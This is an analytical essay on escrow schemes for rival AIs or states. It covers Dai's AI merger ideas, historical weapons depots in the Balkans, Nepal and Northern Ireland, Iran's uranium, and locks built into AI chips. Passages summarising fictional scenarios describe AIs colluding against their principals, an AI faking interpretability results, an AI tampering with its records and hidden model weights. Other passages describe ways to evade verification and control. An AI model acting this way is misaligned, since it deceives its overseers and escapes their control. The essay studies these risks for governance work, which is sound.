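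Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considered two AIs that jointly build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each has to check the new AI only while they are building it, which Dai thought much easier than checking an AI that already exists. He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had rewritten themselves, and he asked who could fill that role when only two groups were left.

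Less than two months later, Dai noted in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) that a weighted average fails when the stake is indivisible. Suppose each of two AIs needs 60 per cent of the universe, and any smaller share is worthless to it. A new AI that pursues the weighted average of their goals will satisfy whichever side has the greater weight, so the other side would rather fight. If the weights are equal, the new AI is indifferent between the two sides and has no reason to choose between them fairly.

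The rivals can solve this by having the new AI make the draw. They transfer their assets first, and the AI then chooses a side at random, using odds they agreed on beforehand. The loser then has nothing left to fight with. The agreed program could also protect the loser's other possessions from the winner. A holder that leaves after the draw can't offer this protection, however large the deposits are.

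Handing assets over to the new AI is also less dangerous than delivering them to a warehouse. Dai later suggested programming the AI so that if B fails to transfer its assets, it acts exactly as A would, and if A fails to, it acts exactly as B would. If A has handed over its 100 units and B hasn't, the AI still uses those units as A would, so B gains nothing by holding back.

#### From mailing list to treaty

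In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered arms control in a period when software designs its own successors and events move too fast for people to supervise properly. A human commission like the one in Leticia would then be too slow to enforce a treaty.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, includes a treaty enforced by an AI built for that purpose in one of its two endings. An American AI and a Chinese AI jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose intended goal is for both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, each country replaces the chips that run its old AI with chips that run Consensus-1.

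An appendix covers the case where one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. The defector has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of its rival's machines. In the example with 100 units each, that is 70 units against 130, so defecting is worth 20, compared with 35 for a fight at the start. By 70 per cent, defecting is worth nothing. The replacement therefore becomes safer as it goes on, because the new machines, unlike weapons in a warehouse, resist whichever side defects.

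*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from 2026, has a less optimistic timetable. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Once auditors can use tamper-resistant devices to confirm that nobody is training AI on the servers, governments restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back online. The treaty could collapse at any point before enough of the new chips are running.

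#### Hidden resources

Either side could keep a secret data centre. According to *AI 2027*, this would be very risky once most of a country's machines ran the new AI, because they would be bound to find and expose it. The data centre would also have to be large. In the example, a side that has handed over everything it declared needs about 36 hidden units before a fight is worthwhile.

The intelligence agencies in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* hope they have kept undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the world's total. If strength is proportional to computing power, even a rival with all the undeclared computing power would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning. But a hidden AI that found a flaw in the software on the treaty chips might have a far better chance than that. It could also wait for years with a copy of its weights on a small drive, which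 a search for data centres would miss.

#### Checking what the rivals have built

In *AI 2027*, two AIs that have already turned against the people they work for design Consensus-1, which keeps the bargain between them. The governments believe they have put their computing power under a neutral enforcer, but Consensus-1 has its designers' goals, and it kills almost everyone once it has nothing to fear from people. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this is. But it describes a real weakness of the proposal, which is that the depositors have to understand the holder they are building.

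Engineers are working on the narrower problem of checking which programs a rival's machines run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers how rivals could verify each other's hardware and code. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic on a rival's network. The rival keeps the recordings, which contain business secrets, and gives the verifier only signed digital fingerprints of them. The verifier can later challenge the rival about what it ran, and the fingerprints stop the rival from changing the recordings undetected.

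Two governments might be able to use tools like these to confirm that every declared chip was running the agreed model. They would still need to know what that model would do once it controlled everything, and nobody can yet reliably predict this from its weights.

Testing the model might not help if the testers depend on a deceptive AI. In *AI 2027*, an AI builds a tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. In the 2026 scenario, two AIs spend a week testing each other. Human scientists can't be sure which AI to believe, partly because one AI has tampered with its own records. Even the AIs that design Consensus-1 aren't entirely confident that it has the goals they agreed on.

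Each side could use its own tools, but this works best when the sides are about equally capable. *AI 2027 Response* calls the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, partly because their power is so unequal. Unequal rivals can still reach a bargain by weighting the draw toward the stronger one, but the weaker one might miss something the stronger one had hidden in the design.

A mistake could be impossible to correct, because nobody could stop a holder that had received all 200 units. The rivals could reduce this risk by handing over only 70 per cent, just enough to make the loser accept the draw. They would keep 60 units between them, giving them a 30 per cent chance of defeating the holder if it turned on them.

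## What happened when armed rivals stored their weapons under outside guard?

Since 1992, armed groups in Croatia, Bosnia, Nepal and Northern Ireland have let outsiders watch over weapons they had agreed to stop using. They stored the weapons so that a ceasefire would hold while politicians negotiated. In all four places, the weapons stayed close to their owners, who could have taken them back.

| Scheme | Where the weapons lay | Who had the keys | Who watched | What a breach would bring | How it ended |
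|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia, 1992–93 | Depots in Serb-held areas | The UN had one, the local Serbs the other | Lightly armed UN troops | Nothing agreed in advance | Serbs took the weapons back when Croatia attacked |
| Sarajevo, 1994–95 | Eight collection points, some with guns still in firing position | At one site, the Serb commander had the truck keys | Small UN detachments | NATO air strikes | Serbs seized weapons in 1994 and 1995, and the UN gave up the sites |
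| Nepal, 2007–12 | Containers in seven Maoist camps | The Maoists | Unarmed UN monitors, until 2011 | A siren and a political crisis | Nepal's army took over the containers |
| Northern Ireland, 2000–05 | Secret IRA dumps | The IRA | Two inspectors, on three visits | Discovery at the next visit | The IRA put its weapons beyond use |

### Croatia's depots with two locks

When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, local Serbs took up arms with the help of the Yugoslav army and gained control of large parts of Croatia. Both sides accepted a ceasefire in January 1992, under a plan by the American mediator Cyrus Vance. The plan called for the Yugoslav army to leave, the local Serb units to disband, and a UN force to look after their weapons until the two sides agreed on who should govern the area.

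*Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Ekwall-Uebelhart, Raevsky and Potgieter, 1996), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that each depot had two locks, one controlled by the UN and the other by a local authority, so neither could unlock it alone. Splitting a decryption key between two parties uses the same idea, but soldiers can break a physical lock.

The plan provided for about 10,400 lightly armed UN infantry in four sectors, who could use force only in self-defence. By July 1992 the Serbs had handed over their tanks, artillery and mortars in two sectors and were doing so in the other two. Ceasefire violations with heavy weapons stopped. However, many of the disbanded soldiers were local men who stayed, and new police and militia units appeared with automatic rifles and some machine guns, although the plan allowed the police only sidearms.

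It also left open who would get the territory. Croatia's government expected the UN to give it back, while the Serb leaders expected the UN to protect them while they built their own state. After a year Croatia stopped waiting, and its army attacked at 7.05 a.m. on 22 January 1993, according to *The Second Serbian-Croatian War* (Svarm, 1993), a report in the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*. Soon afterwards, Serb forces took their heavy weapons out of the UN depots. Serb leaders put the attacking force at 6,000 men, The Independent reported at the time in *Serbs seize weapons back as Croats attack*.

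It is unclear how many depots the Serbs emptied. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues give a figure of about 200 in one passage, citing an Austrian military journal, but elsewhere mention only "a number of" storage areas. They consistently describe Sector West as the exception. The UN commander there was determined to keep the area demilitarised and to protect people on both sides of the line, and the Serbs in the sector didn't take their weapons back. The summer before, he had been disarming people so quickly that his own headquarters worried.

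Croatia broke the ceasefire, so the Krajina Serbs, the Serbs in these areas, weren't reneging on a result. Croatia had also pulled its heavy weapons back from the front without putting them in UN depots. The Serbs were therefore in a position like agent A's after it has made a deposit that B hasn't matched, when it helps A to have the store close by. Here it helped only partly, since the Croatian army still pushed the front back by about 20 kilometres.

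The UN had no way to restore the arrangement. Three days after the attack, the Security Council told Croatia to withdraw and the Serbs to return the weapons. An agreement in April repeated both demands and called for another 2,000 UN troops, who didn't come. In September, Croatian forces overran three more Serb villages. UN troops later found that the Croatian forces had destroyed most of the houses and committed atrocities against civilians. After that, the Serbs were even less willing to disarm.

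### The guns above Sarajevo

In February 1994, a mortar shell killed 68 people in a market in Sarajevo, Bosnia. NATO then gave the Bosnian Serbs besieging the city ten days to move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the centre or put them under UN control, and threatened to bomb them if they refused. They withdrew most of the weapons and handed over 260, which the UN grouped at eight collection points. The mostly Muslim Bosnian army also put most of its heavy weapons in the area under UN control.

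The Los Angeles Times' *Above Sarajevo, Control of Arms Far From Clear* shows how little control the guards had at the collection point in the village of Osjek on the day the deadline passed. Eighteen guns were spread over more than a mile of snowy hillside, some of them still aimed at the city. A British lieutenant had 20-odd men to guard them, and the Serb fighters nearby outnumbered his platoon by at least three to one. The only gun the guards could see from their camp was hitched to a Serb army truck, and the local Serb commander had the keys. Some of the other guns were half an hour's walk away.

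Nobody seemed sure what the guards would do if the Serbs wanted the guns back. An American liaison officer said the British would blow up anyone who tried to take them, but the lieutenant said his men could shoot only if their own lives were in danger.

The UN would have preferred fewer sites. Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues note that the distance between the sites made it easier for the Serbs to accept UN supervision but also let them retake the weapons at any time. The UN commander, General Jean Cot, later said he had needed another 2,000 to 3,000 troops. Yet there was little shelling of Sarajevo for months, and people there went back to a relatively normal life.

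#### Ilidza, August 1994

At 3.50 a.m. on 5 August 1994, Bosnian Serb soldiers took weapons from a collection point that Ukrainian peacekeepers were guarding in the suburb of Ilidza. The Croatian news agency Hina (1994) reported that the UN's chief of staff was demanding them back by 7.15 and that a spokesman had mentioned air strikes. NATO aircraft attacked later that day. They destroyed a Serb armoured vehicle armed with a 76-millimetre gun but hit none of the stolen weapons.

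That evening the speaker of the Bosnian Serb parliament telephoned a UN official to say he regretted the incident. Hina reported that he also hoped no further strikes would be necessary. The Serbs returned the last of the weapons at 3.30 the next afternoon, less than 36 hours after taking them. The UN had first counted a tank and three armoured vehicles. According to Hina, the final list had five items: the tank, two armoured personnel carriers, an armoured vehicle with an anti-aircraft cannon and a separate anti-aircraft system.

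#### May 1995

The same threat failed the next spring. The Serbs had again taken heavy weapons from the collection points, and NATO bombed an ammunition depot near their headquarters at Pale. This time the Serbs captured more than 300 peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely bombing targets. The bombing stopped and the UN abandoned the collection points. The Serbs pulled their guns back only in September, after a bombing campaign of more than two weeks.

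Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues did most of their research before the hostage crisis, and they had already described the need to scatter guards among the depots as a major handicap for air strikes. In effect, the holder had left its own people as hostages with the depositor. More guards at each site could have fought off a small raid, but small detachments deep in Serb territory mainly gave the Serbs more people to capture.

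### Nepal's containers and the IRA's dumps

The guards in Nepal were weaker still, but the arrangement lasted. Maoist rebels and the government made peace in November 2006 after ten years of fighting. The rebels moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones nearby, and locked their weapons in containers at the main camps. Under the agreement, the Maoists kept the key. The UN had a siren and a recording device on the containers, an inventory of their contents, and up to 186 unarmed monitors for the whole country.

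Nepal's army locked up the same number of its own weapons, but this was largely symbolic because the army had roughly 90,000 soldiers and plenty of other guns.

The UN registered 3,475 Maoist weapons and more than 32,000 people in the camps, 19,602 of whom it accepted as genuine fighters after interviewing them. That was nearly six fighters for every weapon, which led many Nepalis to suspect that the Maoists had hidden the rest of their weapons. But in a video that came out in 2009, the Maoist leader, Prachanda, told his fighters that they had really numbered 7,000 or 8,000 and that the leadership had exaggerated to get more of them accepted. Both explanations could be true, and the UN had no way to count any weapons the Maoists had kept back.

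In Northern Ireland the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought for decades to end British rule there, kept possession of its weapons. In May 2000 it agreed to open some of its secret dumps to two outsiders, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa. They made three inspections over the next year, but saw only a few dumps and left no guards. They reported that the dumps held a substantial amount of weapons and explosives, and that they had made sure nobody could use these without the inspectors detecting it.

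The IRA disposed of its weapons in stages between 2001 and 2005 under a separate commission headed by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. Two clergymen, one Catholic and one Protestant, watched the last and largest stage. The IRA never gave its weapons to the British, which its members would have regarded as surrender. The commission published no inventory, but said what it had seen matched the estimates of the British and Irish security forces. A few months later another official body, which monitored paramilitary groups, said it had received reports that the IRA hadn't handed over everything.

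### What the locks and guards changed

None of the guards in these places could have stopped a determined owner from taking the weapons back, but they could make sure that other people found out. At Ilidza, the UN knew when the Serbs had come, and within a day and a half it had a list of what they had taken. It could then demand the return of five particular items and see when the Serbs had returned them all.

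The UN had much more trouble with weapons that had never been stored. On the night after the air strike, somebody fired mortars in western Sarajevo, and the UN couldn't tell exactly where they were fired from. Breaking into a depot is hard to mistake for anything else, but when a party keeps its mortars and agrees not to use them, a violation may look like an accident or someone else's work.

Storing the weapons seems to have done little to delay their use. The Krajina Serbs had tanks and artillery back very soon after the Croatian attack began. At Osjek, the Serbs could have fired most of the guns from where they stood. To cause a longer delay, the UN would have had to move the weapons further away or remove essential parts, and in 1994 it hadn't even inspected them.

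An alarm on stored weapons deters a seizure only if the response is severe enough. In the example with two agents, suppose each stores 80 of its 100 units in a shed it can easily break into. Until the winner collects them, the loser effectively still has 100 units, so its chance of winning is 0.5 and it gains 35 by fighting. An alarm removes the incentive to fight only if it triggers a penalty worth at least 35 to the loser. In January 1993 the response was a Security Council resolution. In August 1994 it was an air strike on one vehicle and the threat of more, which was enough to reverse a seizure of five weapons.

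#### Did the successes need storage at all?

A sceptic could say that the containers in Nepal stayed shut because nobody wanted to go back to war. The Maoists won more seats than any other party in the election of April 2008, and Prachanda became prime minister. The IRA had observed a ceasefire for nearly three years when the inspectors first came, and its political allies in Sinn Féin had seats in government to lose. In the loser's condition, qV > c, what these groups could win by fighting (V) had shrunk and what they could lose by it (c) had grown, whatever their chance of victory (q).

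The Nepalese containers mostly support the sceptic. Prachanda resigned in May 2009 in a quarrel over who commanded the army. His party lost power, but the Maoists still didn't take their guns back. The UN monitors left in January 2011, and the Maoists kept the keys until that September. No outsider guarded the containers in between, and the war didn't resume. The army took over the camps in April 2012.

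Storage probably still helped armed groups show good faith. The Maoists had the key for more than four years, and each day they left the containers shut gave their opponents a little more reason to believe them. A promise to keep their rifles at home wouldn't have had this effect, because nobody could have seen whether they kept it. Inspection of the IRA's arms dumps had a similar purpose. Britain suspended Northern Ireland's new government in February 2000 because the IRA hadn't begun to disarm, and restored it after the IRA offered to open the dumps.

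That kind of reassurance works for people who intend to keep the peace and need to prove it. The loser of a draw may not intend to, because it has just lost something it valued enough to fight for, so Nepal and Northern Ireland are poor guides to how it would behave. The Bosnian Serbs are a closer comparison, because they still wanted what they had been fighting for, and they took weapons back whenever they thought the consequences would be mild enough.

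None of the UN disarmament operations that Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues studied in Croatia and Bosnia significantly changed the strategic balance between the parties. The Serbs around Sarajevo could send most of their guns to other fronts, and the city remained under blockade after the guns left. Armed groups seem to agree most readily to store weapons they can do without. This is another reason for caution, because the two agents in the example would have to store at least 70 per cent of everything they had.

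### Who protects the side that has disarmed?

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), by the political scientist Barbara Walter, argues that disarmed fighters can't enforce the promises made to them. When two countries make peace, each keeps its army, but the two sides in a civil war have to live under one government, so at least one of them has to give up its army. That side may not survive if the other then attacks, so it will often prefer to keep fighting, even if the agreement is a good one.

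She compared wars between 1940 and 1990. About 55 per cent of wars between countries ended in a negotiated settlement, but only about 20 per cent of civil wars did. Negotiations to end a civil war always succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the settlement, and usually failed otherwise. It made little difference what the two sides had been fighting about, or whether they belonged to different ethnic groups.

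"Always" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 20 per cent of the civil wars is only about eight. Outside powers may also be more willing to give guarantees when they expect an agreement to last anyway. But Walter considered a guarantee believable only if the guarantor had its own reason to keep the promise, was willing to use force, and could show that it was. The UN force in Croatia didn't meet that standard because it could shoot only in self-defence.

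Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from the Croatian depots. They argue that disarmament is possible only if the outside force fully and credibly takes over the security of the people it disarms. Sector West was where the UN had seemed to do this. But in May 1995 the Croatian army attacked there too and took the sector within days, and the UN troops didn't stop it.

The worst case was Srebrenica, a mostly Muslim town in eastern Bosnia under Serb siege. In April 1993 its defenders agreed to hand their weapons to the UN, which had declared the town a safe area. They gave up only part of what they had, and much of that was in poor condition. When the Bosnian Serbs attacked in July 1995, the defenders asked the Dutch peacekeepers to return the weapons. The Dutch refused, because defending the town was now the UN's job. The Serbs took the town on 11 July and killed about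 8,000 men and boys over the following days. The stored weapons probably wouldn't have saved Srebrenica. Still, any group considering a deposit can compare it with the Krajina, where depositors broke the locks in 1993 and took their weapons back.

A rival that insists on access to its stored weapons may therefore be planning to renege, or may just be afraid. The holder can't easily tell which, and a lock that stops a rival from reneging also stops a frightened one from defending itself. A guard strong enough to protect the depositor would remove fear as a reason for wanting access, but would also bring back the holder's dilemma.

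#### The evidence on peacekeepers

Later research on peacekeeping in general, rather than on weapons storage, also suggests that outside forces help. Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep, and that after accounting for this, their presence cuts the risk of renewed war by more than half. Missions that the parties had agreed to did about as well as missions with the authority to use force. In her account, peacekeepers help largely by making accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous and by making either side lose more if it breaks the agreement.

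*Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), by Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, looks at UN missions in African civil wars while fighting was still going on. Fewer people died in battle when the UN sent more armed troops, but not when it sent more police or unarmed observers.

The two studies fit the four storage schemes fairly well. Unarmed monitors were enough in Nepal, where both sides had stopped fighting and mainly needed to know what the other was doing. In Croatia and Bosnia, one side or the other still expected to gain from an attack, and a few soldiers with orders to defend themselves weren't enough to change that. A draw for a valuable stake would also leave at least one side expecting to gain from an attack.

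### Uranium in someone else's country

Nuclear material is more likely to stay out of its owner's reach once deposited, because uranium is compact enough to send abroad. A government would then have to invade another country to take it back by force.

In May 2010 Iran, Turkey and Brazil announced a plan that matched escrow in almost every detail. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could post observers there. Within a year the United States, Russia and France would supply 120 kilograms of fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. If the other side broke the terms, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request, "swiftly and unconditionally".

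The transfer never took place. When the IAEA proposed a similar exchange in October 2009, 1,200 kilograms was at least three-quarters of Iran's stock. By May 2010 Iran had made more, and the same amount was only about half. Iran had also begun to enrich some uranium to 20 per cent, which the plan did nothing to stop. The United States and its partners cited both problems and went ahead with new UN sanctions in June, which Turkey and Brazil voted against. Turkey was a plausible holder, but the deposit had become inadequate while the parties were still discussing it.

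Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return. This was an exchange rather than a deposit. Iran enriched a new stock after the agreement broke down.

#### The position in late 2026

The present dispute concerns the roughly 441 kilograms of more highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the bombing began. A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran would have kept it in the country, where Iran would dilute it under IAEA supervision, according to i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026). ynet's *What’s in the US-Iran deal?* (2026) notes that this was a minimum, which left room for something stricter.

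For a few weeks in the autumn, it looked possible that a foreign holder would take Iran's uranium. In September *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Iran had offered to dilute the uranium and transfer it to a third party. On 1 October Vladimir Putin said Russia's offer to take it still stood, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. At the end of that month ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, relayed an Al Arabiya report of a draft framework for talks. Under the draft, the uranium would go to an agreed third country, or Iran would reduce its enrichment. Independent verifiers would check compliance before each phase so that neither side got far ahead of the other in carrying out its commitments, and China might act as guarantor.

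Iran then rejected a transfer, at least in public. A foreign ministry spokesman ruled it out on 9 November, according to *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda* (2026), a report by the Iranian state television channel Press TV. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), published two days later, reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that not "a single atom" would leave and that Iran had told Moscow so. He also denied that Iran was holding any talks with Washington.

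Even if Iran changed its mind, a holder would have trouble showing that the deposit was complete. The IAEA can't verify how much of the uranium survived the bombing or where it is. If 300 kilograms arrived in Russia, the missing 141, possibly enough for about three bombs, might be under rubble or in an undiscovered tunnel. Inspectors would have to search the bombed sites first. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran was still keeping them out on 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed it at the IAEA's board to let them in.

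Iran's answer to the inspectors is close to Walter's argument. It told the IAEA in November that it couldn't discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran may be using the threat as an excuse to hide its uranium, but it has been bombed in two successive years, and none of the proposed holders has offered to defend it after it hands over the uranium.

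## Can chips and weapons be locked in place instead of handed over?

The depots in Croatia had two locks, but the Serbs could break in because the tanks stood on ground they controlled. They would have gained less from breaking in if each tank had also needed a code that only the UN knew. Rivals could try something similar with weapons or chips, so that the owner keeps the asset but can use it only with another party's consent or within a limit built into it.

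A holder that has only codes can stop the rivals from using their weapons but can't use them itself, which eases the holder's dilemma. Locks also suit assets that have to keep working during the draw. For example, the owner of a data centre could keep serving customers while a lock prevented it from training a more powerful model.

The drawback is that the winner usually gets back only its own strength, just as it would if a holder destroyed the loser's units. Each agent in the example therefore has to lock up about 82 per cent of its strength instead of 70.

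### Chips in another country

The simplest way to lock chips in place is to keep them far from their owner. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country where it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise not to threaten other countries' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, since the United States could keep using them. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

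*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a version for two rivals, in which both put chips in a data centre that a neutral country or an international body controls. Normally, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. A state that quit the agreement would lose its chips there, so its promise to stay would be more believable. The two sides could move their chips in gradually and in step, much as the two agents made their deposits in rounds.

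For a draw, hosting chips abroad has an advantage over storing them in a warehouse. An agent physically holds its chips at home, but chips abroad work for whoever has a valid login, so the host can transfer them by changing the accounts. Suppose each agent has 80 of its 100 units abroad and the loser reneges. If the host only cuts off the loser's access, the loser has 20 units against the winner's 100, which gives it a 0.167 chance of winning a fight, just high enough to make fighting worthwhile. If the host also gives the loser's chips to the winner, that chance falls to 0.1 and the loser does better to accept the result.

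This assumes that the host acts in time. The loser could use its chips abroad to prepare an attack on the winner's computers, and the host might notice nothing until the attack began. The loser could also train a better model there and copy the weights home before reneging. To prevent the copying, a gateway could encrypt all data leaving the building with one key from each side, so that neither side could read it alone. But the loser could still hide data in an output that the winner had agreed to release, such as in final digits that look like noise.

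*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that a neutral data centre gives its host little power if the rivals use it only to check each other's compliance. But if it contains most of both rivals' computing power, the host could wipe the chips and run its own models on them. Spreading the chips across several centres in different countries would reduce this danger and make it harder for one host to extort concessions by threatening a shutdown.

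Outsiders could break in too. According to the same study, no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hackers. It also predicts that each side might want the right to wipe or destroy every storage device in the building if there is a physical attack. Rivals who planned a draw couldn't allow this right, because the loser could use it to even the odds again.

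### The American rule of November 2026

Chinese AI companies already depend on chips abroad, though not as part of any agreement. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, so Chinese companies have been renting them in other countries. In November 2026, the American agency that runs export controls announced a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a supplier of advanced chips anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the American government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

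How much a cut-off would hurt a company depends on what it can do without those chips. A Chinese developer might, for example, release a major model every six months, and need a year for each one if it lost its chips abroad. The threat of a cut-off would be serious, but the developer would keep much of its strength because it could still release a major model every year.

The rule also works slowly. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports, but the rule doesn't switch off the chips they already have. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but a customer might still stay below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

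A government thinking of putting its chips abroad would notice that the rule doesn't punish anyone for breaking a promise. The United States changed the terms on its own, and a country hosting the chips could do the same.

#### Whose data centre is it?

A host country's law applies to a data centre on its territory, but another government may have authority over the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported use in AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

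These figures are rough, because they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 and Richardson and colleagues could not find an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. Still, the figures show that a data centre in a neutral country may not be neutral.

Richardson and colleagues also distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on whether a government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates. Suppose China and the United States put chips in a building run by an American company in a neutral country. China wins the draw, and the host's government orders the company to transfer the American chips to China, but Washington orders the company not to. Who gets the chips depends on which order the technicians obey, so before choosing a host, rivals would need to know who employs the people with the administrator passwords.

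### A lock inside the chip

Rivals could keep their chips at home if the lock were part of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this, called flexHEG.

#### What the lock checks

The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which checks it against a set of rules. These rules might limit how much computing can go into a single model, require a valid licence for large jobs, or stop the chip if it leaves an agreed area. The owner can use the guarantee processor only to prove what the chip has done, or set it to block any job that breaks the rules.

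Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so limiting each chip separately would achieve little. Instead, the guarantee processors exchange signed messages and add up their totals. They can then prove to a rival that training a model used less than the agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.

The rules can only cover what is visible in the computation. A company may search a computer system for weaknesses in order to repair them or to exploit them, and the computation may look the same either way. After a draw, a rule could limit how much computing the loser does, but it could hardly ensure that the loser uses the permitted computing peacefully.

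#### Who can change the rules

Changing the rules takes a software update signed by the required parties, which could be the owner alone or a group of governments. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that different kinds of update could need different signatures, and that an update could change who has to sign the next one. The guarantee processor can also require a new update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stop the chip if none arrives.

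Two rivals could use this to enforce the result of a draw. If every update needed both their signatures, the loser could refuse to sign, and all the chips in both countries would stop within three months, making the odds even again. The rivals would do better to add a neutral party and require any two of the three signatures. The winner and the neutral party could then keep the winner's chips running and let the loser's stop.

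A loser that reneged just after an update could keep using its chips for almost three months. Weekly updates would shorten that period, but then a week-long failure at the neutral party's office could stop the chips of a loser that had kept its word. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes a similar weakness in licences that need every key. If there are five keys in five places, anyone who destroys one prevents all future licences.

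The same locks could make model weights a better stake. A depositor can normally keep a copy of its model, but Petrie and colleagues describe chips that encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave the chip, so that only approved chips can run them. If two rivals trained a model this way from the start, the loser could have a copy but be unable to run it. After the draw, the signatories would approve the winner's chips and withdraw approval from the loser's.

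#### What happens when someone breaks in

If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secrets, including the key it uses to sign its reports. The mechanism can also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish an enclosure that shows signs of tampering from one that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. Signs of tampering are enough to check what a state has done, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement will avoid leaving evidence that it cheated. Promises about the future require enclosures that disable the chip, since a state that no longer cares about being caught could otherwise open the enclosures and remove the guarantee processors.

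The loser of a draw may decide to fight openly, and then it doesn't need to hide anything. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes instead that a cheater wants to stay hidden, so inspectors only have to catch it once. A draw therefore needs the more difficult kind of enclosure, one that ruins the chip before a government's best engineers can get inside.

#### How ready is it?

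In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build this decade. But they estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to their leading chips. Older, unlocked chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Locked chips would therefore replace unlocked ones for that work about four to eight years after serious development began.

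Companies could add the parts to existing chips sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate the chip from a part added later. New low-level software would be quicker still, but on some chips an attacker can disturb the voltage as the chip checks a signature and make it accept a forged one.

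*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described flexHEGs as conceptual and recommended working on simpler licensing systems in parallel. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still thought the technology might take several years to develop.

Rival governments would also have to trust the finished chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust. Publishing the design isn't enough, because the factory might not follow it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without altering its circuit layout, by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded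 only with extremely simple chips.

### Codes, shields and automatic penalties

Governments have locked weapons in place for much longer. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began to fit them in the 1960s, first to weapons it kept in allied countries in Europe. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals but not the armed forces as a whole, because the government that owns the weapon also has the code. In a draw, someone other than that government would have to keep the code.

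A similar situation arose when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving nearly 2,000 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine while Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine's experienced missile engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes. But by 1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia in return for compensation and security assurances, so nobody found out how long the locks would have lasted. An owner that has both the weapon and people who understand it can probably replace any lock eventually, so a code mainly delays use of the weapon.

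#### Weapons that only defend

In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons with built-in limits on their use in an attack. The strictest version can fire only after an enemy has attacked.

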